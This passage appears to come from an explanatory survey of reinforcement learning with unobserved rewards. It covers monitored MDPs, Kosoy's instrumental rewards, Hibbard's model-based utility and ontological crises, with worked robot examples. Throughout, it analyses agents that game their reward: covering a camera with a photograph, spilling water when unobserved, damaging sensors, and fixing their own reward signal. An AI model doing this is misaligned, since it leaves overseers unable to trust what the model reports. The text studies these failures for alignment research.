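2. By the law of total expectation, averaging these conditional averages over all histories and actions gives the overall average, so E[R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[R(hₜ, aₜ)].
3. Multiplying both sides by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗR(hₜ, aₜ)].

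The last step assumes that the run is finite, or that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The first step would fail if someone who could see the floor were steering the robot, because their choices would reveal something about the floor.

Every policy has the same expected return as before, so the same policies are optimal. The agent now faces an ordinary MDP whose states are histories, which it can always see. This doesn't make the problem easier, because the hidden states still determine the probabilities of the next observation.

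The two rewards agree only on average, so their totals can differ in a single run. A designer who also cares about the variance of the return might rank policies differently after the conversion.

### A photograph that may already be there

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that someone attached the photograph over the robot's lens before the run began. The robot knows this probability but not whether anyone did this, and it scrubs once.

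| Lens at the start | Scrub | Probability | Floor | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Works | 0.4 | clean | clean |
| Open | Fails | 0.4 | dirty | dirty |
| Covered | Works | 0.1 | clean | clean |
| Covered | Fails | 0.1 | dirty | clean |

The image is clean with probability 0.6, and both the image and the floor are clean with probability 0.5. If the robot sees "clean", the floor is clean with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. The state-based reward in this room depends on the floor after the action, so the robot can use the new image to calculate the expected reward, which is 5/6. The observation-based reward is 1.

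If the robot sees "dirty", both rewards are 0, so the converted reward averages 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, which is the chance that the scrub works. The observation-based reward averages 0.6 because it also counts cases where a dirty floor looks clean.

The difference affects whether the robot should check its lens. Suppose it has seen "clean" after its first scrub and has two steps left. From now on, each scrub reduces its reward by 0.2, and it can feel its lens with its gripper without using a step. The probability that the lens is covered is now 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

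With the state-based reward, a robot that doesn't check should wait twice, which earns 2 × 5/6 = 5/3 on average. Another scrub would raise the chance of a clean floor by 1/12 at each of the two steps. This gain of 1/6 is less than the cost of 0.2. Checking can change the decision:

| Result of the check | Probability | Best plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens open, so the floor is clean | 2/3 | Wait twice | 2 |
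| Lens covered, so the floor is clean with probability 1/2 | 1/3 | Scrub, then wait | 2 × 3/4 − 0.2 = 1.3 |

The average is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.77, which is 0.1 more than without the check. The robot should therefore accept a loss of up to 0.1 in reward to check its lens. With the observation-based reward, it should accept no loss, because the next two images will be clean whatever it finds, as long as the photograph stays in place. If the photograph might fall off, even a robot rewarded only for clean images would have some reason to find out what is behind it.

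The converted reward preserves the expected return of every policy, including policies that check, so it also preserves the value of checking. Checking raises the expected return only by letting the agent choose better afterwards. Without a better choice, the expected reward becomes 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, which still averages 5/6.

Not every reward based on the robot's beliefs has this property. Suppose the designer gave the robot 1 whenever it was at least 80% sure the floor was clean. At 5/6, the robot is already sure enough, so it could wait twice and earn 2. Checking could not raise this total. If the lens turned out to be open, the robot would still earn 2, but if it turned out to be covered, the robot would be only half sure the floor was clean and would have to take a penalty for more scrubbing to earn anything. The robot would therefore avoid the check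 even if the check itself carried no penalty.

### What the conversion costs

The converted reward depends on the robot's beliefs as well as on its goal. If the initial probability of a covered lens is p, the expected state reward after one scrub and a clean image is 0.5/[p + 0.5(1 − p)] = 1/(1 + p). This is 5/6 when p is 0.2 and 2/3 when p is 0.5. A robot that is certain the lens started open has p = 0, so it calculates a reward of 1 and sees no point in checking, even though the floor is clean only half the time if the lens was covered.

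The proof therefore guarantees the expected return under the probabilities used in the conversion, and those probabilities may be wrong. The conversion also does not preserve regret, because regret compares the agent with one that knew the true environment from the start (see the next section).

The converted reward can also be much more complicated than the original. The original, "1 if the floor is clean", depends on one fact about the room. The converted reward depends on the history: it is 5/6 for a clean image after one scrub but 0 for a clean image after one wait, because waiting cannot clean the floor, so the image must come from the photograph. If the robot scrubs k more times after its first scrub and clean image, the reward rises to 1 − (1/6)(1/2)ᵏ.

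The robot doesn't need to store its whole history to calculate these numbers because, as Baisero and Amato note, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for optimal control. In this room, the belief state consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of floor and lens. A real building has too many possible states for a robot to store an exact probability for each, so it would have to approximate its beliefs and therefore its reward.

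These calculations also assume that the robot never receives the state-based reward. If a sensor under the floor sent it that reward after the first scrub, the robot would know from a reward of 1 that the floor was clean, and it would no longer need the estimate of 5/6.

### Rewards that do not always reach the agent

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that see the full state but only some of their rewards. One example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water when the owner is out and the sensors miss it, the robot receives no penalty, but the spill is still undesirable.

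A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, combines two processes, the environment and the monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment generates a reward rᵉ from its state and the agent's action. The monitor then determines what the agent sees, either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means the reward is unobserved. The monitor also has its own reward, rᵐ, such as a penalty for requesting feedback. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including environment rewards it never sees.

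The environment reward depends on the state, and the monitor cannot change it. If the household robot instead maximised only the feedback it received, it could avoid penalties by spilling water when nobody was watching. Parisi and colleagues say that an agent should not treat missing feedback as indifference, or damage sensors to avoid bad feedback. They also consider delaying the penalty until the owner comes home to a wet floor. The reward would then depend on the history, unless the state recorded the spill, and the penalty might never come if the water dried before the owner returned.

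The agent in a Mon-MDP has a different problem from the cleaning robot. The cleaning robot knows its reward function but is unsure of the state, so it can average over states. The household robot sees the state but doesn't know the reward function, and it has to learn it from the rewards it does observe. This is possible in principle if the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or none, and if the agent can sometimes observe the reward for every action in every state. (A person with a partial view may instead give a wrong reward, a problem that a later section discusses.)

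To observe a reward, an agent may have to take an action it knows is suboptimal. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which reduces its total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, and so without seeing the reward. But the agent cannot learn this without first pressing the button.

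Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that an action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. In the corridor, an optimistic agent goes to the nearer coin, observes no reward and keeps going back because it has no reason to revise its estimate. The algorithm in *Beyond Optimism* instead counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including the state of the monitor. It sends the agent to the least-tried combination whenever log t / N exceeds a threshold, where t is the time step and N is the count for that combination. Otherwise the agent takes the action it estimates to be best. Exploration becomes rarer but never stops, and the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if every reward is sometimes observable.

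### Rewards that never reach the agent

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe the result of going left, so it cannot distinguish the world with a snake there from the world with the treasure, and the two have different optimal policies.

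Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be optimal if every reward the agent can never observe had the lowest possible value, as Parisi and colleagues proposed when they introduced Mon-MDPs. Wyeth and Hutter apply the same kind of pessimism to missing probabilities. Here, pessimism sends the agent to the gold, while an agent that averages over possibilities might go left. Suppose the gold is worth 1, the treasure 4 and the snake −1. If the agent considers the treasure and the snake equally likely, going left is worth 1.5 on average, so it would go left every time without ever learning whether that was a mistake. The pessimistic agent doesn't need these probabilities, but it gives up the treasure even when the treasure is there.

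Pessimism could also stop an agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm that Kazemipour and colleagues propose has two parts. One searches for rewards the agent has not yet observed. The other plans using optimistic estimates of the rewards the agent has observed and assumes the worst case for the rest. The algorithm learned faster than the one from *Beyond Optimism* in more than four dozen test environments. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first bound on how much experience an agent needs in a Mon-MDP, which holds even if some rewards are never observable.

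### Guessing the missing rewards

These algorithms learn about each state separately, so the agent can't use a reward observed in one state to learn about a similar state. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) instead use observed rewards to train a neural network, the reward model, to predict the reward from the state and action. A second network learns how to act from the predicted rewards, so the agent can keep learning when it receives no feedback. The agent therefore computes a reward internally as an estimate of a state-based one.

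The experiments simulate a robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid for 100 steps. It receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step, there is a 5% chance that some plant becomes drier. Even this simple world has more than 10²¹ states, too many to list in a table.

In the "binary" environment, the robot can see its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared the reward model with two simpler methods. One counts an unobserved reward as 0, and the other ignores any step without an observed reward.

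| Treatment of unobserved rewards | When the trained robot asks for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Predict them with the reward model | It soon stops asking |
| Count them as 0 | Always |
| Ignore those steps | When it waters a plant |

The robot with the reward model came close to the best possible return. Watering a dry plant without monitoring earns the robot 1. Counting missing rewards as 0 makes monitoring look better, because watering then seems to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it.

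In the "half-room" environment, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, no agent can be sure of finding the best policy here, because the rewards on the right could be anything. The robot with the reward model nevertheless watered the plants properly on both sides, because the network treated plants on the right like plants on the left. This assumption that the two sides are alike plays the same role as the cleaning robot's prior probability for the photograph. The observed rewards don't establish it, and how well the robot behaves depends on how accurate it is.

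The assumption is false in the third environment. The right half now also contains four cacti, and watering a cactus earns −1. The robot never sees this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input encodes them differently. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation. In the 2026 journal version, they measure it as the reward model's mean squared error on unobserved rewards divided by its error on observed ones.

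The ratio of the model's error on unobserved rewards to its error on observed ones was 1.004 ± 0.013 in the half-room, so the model predicted both equally well. With the cacti, the ratio was about 2 × 10⁹, with a reported uncertainty of roughly 7 × 10¹³. This figure is too unstable to show how much worse the predictions were, because the error on observed rewards falls almost to zero and the ratio keeps growing with training even if the error on cacti stays the same. The watering is clearer evidence of the failure.

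To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws N of these models and averages the k lowest predictions. They tested it in a "botanical garden", where cacti grow in both halves and the unmonitored half also contains new kinds of plants. Each kind of plant has a three-digit code, with 110 for ordinary plants and 011 for cacti. The table gives the number of waterings per run with a single reward model and the factors by which the cautious policies changed it.

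| Plant | Single model | 5 lowest of 10 | Lowest of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, code 100 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, code 111 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, code 010 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

No policy watered the other two new kinds, 001 and 101. The single-model policy watered code 100 often, perhaps because it is the exact opposite of the cactus code. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as much, and watered ordinary plants more. Some of this improvement comes from combining many models, since a policy that averaged all 10 predictions also watered the new plants less than the single-model policy did.

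This result shows that the robot can become more careful with unfamiliar plants, but caution may be wrong if a new plant needs water. It also does not show that the method would have protected the cacti in the previous environment, because in the botanical garden the robot had already observed the penalty for watering them. The method works only if the models' predictions differ for something unfamiliar. If all 500 models had learned to treat a cactus like any other plant, even the lowest prediction would have favoured watering it.

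## Can an agent pursue things it never observes?

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy uses the example of a charitable donation to show that an agent can try to bring about things it does not perceive. Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually cannot see the result when it happens, and may never see it. If her reward depended only on what she observed, a convincing receipt would be worth as much to her as a life saved. Kosoy looks for rewards that depend on hidden conditions but that an agent can still learn to pursue.

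### A reward that nothing reveals

Kosoy's first example shows why it isn't enough to define a reward on hidden states. The agent starts in state s₀, where the reward is 1/2. Every action then takes it to s₊, where the reward is 1, or to s₋, where the reward is 0. There are two actions, a₊ and a₋, and two hypotheses about what they do:

- T₊: a₊ always leads to s₊, and a₋ always leads to s₋.
- T₋: a₊ always leads to s₋, and a₋ always leads to s₊.

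The agent receives the same observation at every step, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true. It knows the reward of each state, and no mistake is permanent, but it still cannot learn which action to take.

The previous section replaced a hidden reward with its expected value, which leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected reward here is 1/2 at every step, whatever the agent does. However, the conversion changes the agent's regret, the gap between what it earns and what it would have earned had it known the true environment from the start. With a discount of γ, an agent that knows the true hypothesis earns 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). An agent that doesn't know earns 1/2 per step on average, for a total of 1/(2(1 − γ)). The table gives the totals for γ = 0.9.

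| Reward | Agent that does not know the hypothesis | Agent that knows it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected reward | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, the informed agent knows what its actions do, but its reward is still an average over both hypotheses, as if it did not know. The regret is 0 because the conversion leaves out the reward the agent loses through ignorance, whereas a regret of 0 normally means that the agent has nothing left to learn. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to use the hidden reward itself.

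She compares the agent in this example to a version of Alice who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition affect nothing else in the world. The people in Africa are different, because someone could travel there and check on them.

### States that an experiment could tell apart

Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every observation after every possible future sequence of actions and observations. Two hidden states correspond to the same instrumental state if all these probabilities are the same for both. This is true of s₊ and s₋ in the example above, so they must have the same reward.

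In the room from the first section, the photograph never comes off, so once it covers the lens, the robot will see the same images whether the floor is clean or dirty. The two conditions are then one instrumental state, so no reward on instrumental states can express "keep the floor clean, including behind the photograph". If the robot could take the photograph down, it could look at the floor, and the reward could distinguish a clean floor from a dirty one even while the photograph was up.

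An instrumental reward function R must also be continuous and affine. Affine means that for any two instrumental states μ and μ′, and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)μ′) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(μ′).

So the reward of a mixture must be the average of the rewards of its parts. Suppose a box has two levers and a lamp, and stops working after one pull. The lamp might light for both levers, for neither, for the left one only or for the right one only. One mixture is an even chance of "both" or "neither", and another is an even chance of "left only" or "right only". In both mixtures, each lever has a 1/2 probability of lighting the lamp. Because the agent has only one pull, no experiment can distinguish the mixtures, so they are the same instrumental state. The table gives the expected value of two possible rewards.

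| Reward | "Both" or "neither" | "Left only" or "right only" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the two levers do the same thing, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the levers that light the lamp | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first reward is not affine, because it would have to give one instrumental state two different values, and the second does not have this problem. If the box kept working, the agent could pull both levers in turn and learn whether they do the same thing, so the first reward would also be allowed.

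The continuity requirement is the same as for utilities over histories, but applied to what the agent could observe from now on. It rules out a function that equals 1 if the lamp will ever light, because no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to settle whether it will.

The agent can estimate the second reward with one pull. It chooses a lever at random and records 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it does not. For a "left only" box, the result is never 1/2, but it averages 1/2 over many such boxes, so the estimate is unbiased. Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward has an experiment of this kind. For any continuous affine R with values between 0 and 1, there is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, and a rule r that gives each resulting history h a number between −2 and 2, such that

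R(μ) = E[r(h)],

where μ is the instrumental state at the start of the experiment. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to stop, scored by a bounded rule, defines an instrumental reward. An agent can therefore have a goal about something it never actually observes, provided that it could carry out an experiment that depends on it.

Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. For any policy, some semi-instrumental reward makes it optimal, by the kind of construction described two sections ago. Kosoy thinks instrumental rewards are a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment. But constant rewards are also instrumental, and every policy is optimal for a constant reward,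 so saying that an agent maximises an instrumental reward is informative only if the reward makes some policies better than others.

### A box with a shutter

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box that contains scrap metal, mice running around, and mechanical manipulators that can shape the metal. Levers on the outside control the manipulators, and sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter and look through a window, but it can't control the manipulators while the shutter is open. Opening the shutter also makes them move chaotically, which ruins whatever they have made. Clippy therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it can't see the paperclips it most wants to preserve.

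A simplified version shows when looking is worthwhile. Suppose there are two ways to work the levers. One makes a paperclip and keeps it in shape, while the other turns everything back into scrap. Clippy thinks each is equally likely to be the right one and cannot tell from the sounds which one it is. Working the levers and opening the shutter each take one step. Clippy gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends with a paperclip in the box.

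If Clippy never looks, it earns 1/2 per step on average. To find out which method works, it can try one and then open the shutter. The first step earns 1/2 on average, and the second earns 0 because opening the shutter ruins any paperclip. Clippy can then use the right method for the rest of the run.

| Steps in the run | Knows the right method | Looks once | Never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
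| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 50 |

An agent that looks once has a regret of at most 1.5 however long the run is, while an agent that never looks has a regret that keeps growing. An agent rewarded only for the paperclips it saw would instead open the shutter every other step, which would ruin each paperclip it saw.

Kosoy proves a general bound on regret for a setting where the agent sees the state of the environment but may not know what that state means for its reward. Her example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some to find out whether gold is heavier. Parisi and colleagues' household robot similarly sees the state but not always the reward. Kosoy also mentions earlier work by Krueger and colleagues (2016), in which the agent can ask to see its reward at any time for a fixed penalty.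 Her theory allows experiments that take many steps and change the environment.

The proof uses an agent that alternates between acting and experimenting. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then runs the experiment that estimates its reward. It then updates its beliefs and repeats. The bound assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the experiment's average length is limited. It also assumes that there are no traps, so a bad position can reduce the agent's future reward by only a limited amount.

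Under these assumptions, the average regret per step approaches zero as γ approaches 1 and the agent gives more weight to the distant future, whereas in the first example it approaches 1/2. The bound on regret is larger if the experiment takes longer, a bad position reduces future reward more, or the set of possible reward functions is more complex. It shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent can see its rewards. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, reducing 1 − γ by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 10 instead of about 32. Kosoy warns that another term, which depends on the complexity of the possible environments, may matter in practice even though it shrinks faster. She left the case where the agent cannot see the full state to later work.

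### Death and self-sacrifice

Instrumental rewards do not easily account for goals that are achieved after the agent is destroyed. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. Blocking them may be the right choice, even though survival helps with most goals. But her theory assumes that actions and observations continue forever, so it has to represent the robot's death in some other way.

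The simplest way to represent the robot's death is to add a special observation that it receives at every step after its death and never before. Every death then leads to the same instrumental state and the same reward, whether or not the person survives. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it is working and the person is alive, and 0 per step if it outlives the person. If the reward for death is 0, the robot has no reason to block the bullets, because it receives nothing afterwards whether it dies or the person does. If the reward for death is more than 0, the robot will block them, but it will also destroy itself if the person dies first. No single value gives the intended behaviour in both cases.

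Another option is to treat the dead robot as a "ghost" that still observes the world but can no longer affect it. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might believe something like this, because the simplest program that predicts a camera's images may keep producing them after the robot has shut down. The person's survival would then affect the ghost's observations, and so could affect the reward. Kosoy calls this a very fragile construction that is unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

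Death is also a trap, and the regret bound excludes traps. If the designer gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn, there can be many "dead" states that all produce the same observation but have different rewards. This handles self-sacrifice easily, but it brings back the unobservable rewards that Kosoy was trying to avoid. She suggests instead combining instrumental rewards with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who knows about the traps. Rewards would be unrestricted after death and instrumental before it, and the agent would have to know a safe way to estimate them. Such an agent would also help with its own shutdown if the advisor's behaviour indicated that it should. Kosoy thought it plausible that one could prove a regret bound for this combination, but she had not done so.

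### Utility over the variables of a model

Another way to give an agent goals about hidden things is to define its utility on the variables of its own model of the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, takes the idea from his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model that he inferred from his observations.

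His agent calculates utility in two steps. First, it finds the program q₀ that best explains its history h:

q₀ = arg max over q of P(h|q) ρ(q),

where P(h|q) is the probability that program q produces the history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. Second, it averages over the hidden events that could have happened inside that program:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z).

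Here z is a possible history of the program's internal states, and u_q₀ is a utility that may depend on them.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, when the model's variables don't exist yet. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification that the agent later matches to something in the model. In his example, the world has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of the previous values of r and v was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is reversed. The agent observes s and v but not r.

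The agent's utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. After enough training, it is very likely to learn a model with three hidden variables, because two could not explain the repeating sequence of seven observations. In that model, the unobserved variable is r, which always equals the value of s one step earlier. The agent observes s, so it always knows r while it keeps observing. If it replaced its observations with values of its own choosing, random changes in s would gradually make it lose track of r, so it has a reason to keep observing the environment.

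The variable r also satisfies Kosoy's condition. The agent never sees r directly, but v takes the value of r one step later, so looking at v is an experiment that reveals r. The example shows that an agent can pursue something it doesn't perceive, but not that it can pursue something with no observable effects.

In Hibbard's approach, the goal refers to whatever fits the specification. When the model changes, the agent searches the new model for a match, which may differ from the previous one. If the new model had two unobserved variables, or none, the specification above would fail, and the agent would either stop working properly or keep learning to try to find a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write better specifications, using text, images or recordings. For example, the utility might be 1 when a particular person, John Smith, is healthy. Hibbard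 leaves open how to match such descriptions to a learned model, and he accepts that the approach cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that an agent infers its model from its whole history, so a utility defined through that model must be a function of the whole history. Such a utility is therefore formally defined over histories, even when it concerns the health of someone the agent cannot see.

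A utility function on states can favour tampering as much as one on observations can, because the state includes the condition of the agent's reward signal, so it still matters which variable the utility depends on. Everitt and Hutter describe such a function in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where utility is highest when the agent has fixed its own reward signal at 1. They report that Hibbard considers his own proposal different in spirit from the functions they analyse.

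Mennen removes the matching step altogether in the blog post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. The post responds to Heinisch's version of AIXI and objects that its utility still depends only on what the agent can see. AIXI already considers every program that could be producing its observations, so Mennen makes the utility a function of the program and the agent's actions. For a fixed sequence of actions y, the agent adds up

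Σ_q U(q, y) 2^(−ℓ(q))

over all programs q that agree with its history, where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Two programs can produce the same observations and still have different utilities, because U depends on everything that happens inside them.

This utility never needs translation, because it covers every program the agent could come to believe in. But the designer has to supply a function that can identify what happens in any program and assign a value to it. For the cleaning robot, U would have to locate the floor in a program that might represent the room as atoms, as a grid of squares or in a form that no person would recognise.

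The approach also allows goals that depend on facts no experiment can settle. Suppose one program simulates the people Alice wants to help, and another produces all the same observations without simulating anyone. If U gives the two programs different values, the agent has to rely on their prior weights, which depend only on the programs' lengths, because no observation could change the ratio of these weights.

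### When the model changes

An agent that learns may come to reject the model in which its designer stated its goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a model. In his example, a designer defines temperature by the movement of atoms and gives an agent the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

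A utility function over percepts avoids the crisis, because the set of possible percepts stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the agent's effects on the world and percepts are only a proxy for them. He instead uses a map φ to translate the old utility function into the new model. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

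To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction and looks for the pair that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. Ideally, translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating the prediction back would give the same answer as the original model. The two models would also agree on what the agent will observe. He quantifies departures from both ideals with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and minimises the total.

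De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The third column below follows from his best result, and the last column applies his map to a different goal.

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third cell |
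|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability about 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal still applies in the longer corridor because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The other goal is less clear because the old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. The map supports choosing the cell one step from the right, but nothing in the original goal shows that the designer wanted this.

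This method uses the structure of the two models, not the names of their states, to determine what the goal refers to. Suppose an agent in Kosoy's first example started with T₊ and then switched to T₋. The method would match the old s₊ with the state that a₊ leads to in the new model, which is called s₋, so the agent would keep taking a₊. The two hypotheses no longer disagree about what to do, because they differ only in their labels.

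De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Kosoy's instrumental rewards avoid the crisis in another way, because they depend only on predictions of what the agent would observe, and every model makes such predictions. But a designer usually starts with a goal defined in one particular model. To turn it into an instrumental reward, the designer has to extend it to situations that the original model could not represent. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension and leaves the details to future research. She does not know whether de Blanc's translation would produce an instrumental reward.

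Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a similar difficulty between a person and an AI that is trying to learn what the person wants. The AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures do not show it. The person ranks this world about as high as one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the second. They can only judge the worlds by the pictures, but their values concern latent variables, things in their model of the world that they do not observe directly.

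The AI therefore has to find out what in its own model corresponds to the variables in the person's model. There may be no match, as when someone cares about the wishes of ghosts, a variable that a better model would leave out. Wentworth expects that a general matching method can work in most cases, as long as it reports an error in cases like this one instead of returning a wrong answer. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues that the AI should also use the person's prior beliefs, because otherwise it could pursue the right goal with a plan that depends on beliefs the person has no reason to trust.

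Wentworth also tests Kosoy's restriction with an example. Suppose people pay to have their names engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would not want someone to remove the plaque just before launch, even though they might never find out. Once the spacecraft is so far away that no experiment could reveal whether the plaque is there, the plaque being there and the plaque being gone count as the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward could still favour engraving the names while someone can check, but it could not give any value to the plaque's continued existence after that. If people do care about this, an instrumental reward cannot fully express their values.

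Kosoy has since outlined a way for an agent to care about hidden variables. The designer defines the reward in a deliberately vague model, which allows a range of probabilities for what happens next instead of one exact set. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map from its states to the states of the vague model, and each detailed state gets the reward of the vague state it maps to. The vague model never changes, so the goal keeps its meaning while the agent learns. Kosoy leaves open what the agent could be guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

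In Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what results they produce, rather than on observations or the states of a particular model. If a person's mind is a computation, an agent could value that person's experiences wherever they occur, even if it never observes them. Kosoy considers it unclear whether the theory gives a reasonable account of human values.

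## Will an agent rewarded for what it observes change the world or change its observations?

In the room from the first section, the robot can scrub a dirty floor or put a photograph of a clean room over its lens. If it earns a reward of 1 for each "clean" image, the photograph is the better choice.

### Solving the room

Suppose the lens is open, the floor is dirty and n steps remain. If the robot scrubs, the floor becomes clean with probability 1/2 and stays clean, so the robot earns 1 at each of the n steps. If the scrub fails, the robot earns nothing for that step and tries again with n − 1 steps left. The expected reward is therefore

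vₙ = ½n + ½vₙ₋₁, with v₀ = 0,

which gives v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = 1.25 and v₃ = 2.125. Adding up the chances of a clean floor after each step gives the same total, 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.875. The table compares this with other plans, using the three rewards from the first section.

| Plan | Observation-based | State-based | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, then wait twice | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover, then scrub twice | 3 | 1.25 | 0 |
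| Scrub three times | 2.125 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| Scrub until the image is clean, then cover | 2.125 | 2.125 | 0.875 |

With the observation-based reward, the robot can earn at most 3, and it is certain to earn 3 only if it covers its lens immediately. With the state-based reward, covering the lens early wastes a step, but covering it once the floor is clean doesn't reduce the reward.

The result depends on the room as well as on the reward. If fixing the photograph in place took two steps and the lens stayed open until the second, using the photograph would earn n − 1 in a run of n steps. Scrubbing earns slightly more, n − 1 + (1/2)ⁿ, so the robot would clean the floor. If the floor could get dirty again after cleaning, using the photograph would again earn more in a long enough run.

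### Why a better rule for images does not help

A designer might try to repair the observation-based reward by giving no reward for a clean image at the first step, because it looks too good to be true. The robot would then have no reason to hurry, but it could still use the photograph. As explained earlier, no utility function over observation-only histories can make scrubbing the only best policy, because the robot can guarantee any possible sequence of images without scrubbing (see the table).

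| Images | Chance if the robot scrubs three times | Plan that guarantees them |
|---|---|---|
| clean, clean, clean | 1/2 | Cover at the first step |
| dirty, clean, clean | 1/4 | Wait once, then cover |
| dirty, dirty, clean | 1/8 | Wait twice, then cover |
| dirty, dirty, dirty | 1/8 | Wait three times |

The expected value of any policy is a weighted average of the values of these four sequences, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Therefore, for every reward computed from images alone, some optimal policy never scrubs.

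A designer who also cares about risk faces the same problem. If the robot chooses at random among the plans in the last column, with the probabilities in the middle column, it produces exactly the same distribution of images as it would by scrubbing, so no penalty on the variance of the total could distinguish the two policies.

A reward that also depends on actions can favor scrubbing over covering the lens. A reward of 1 for each scrub makes scrubbing three times the only best policy, but it also rewards the robot for scrubbing a clean floor. The history-based reward, which gives 1 for a clean image only if the robot has never covered its lens, is more sensible. If it also subtracts 0.01 for each scrub, the only best policy is to scrub until the first clean image and then wait.

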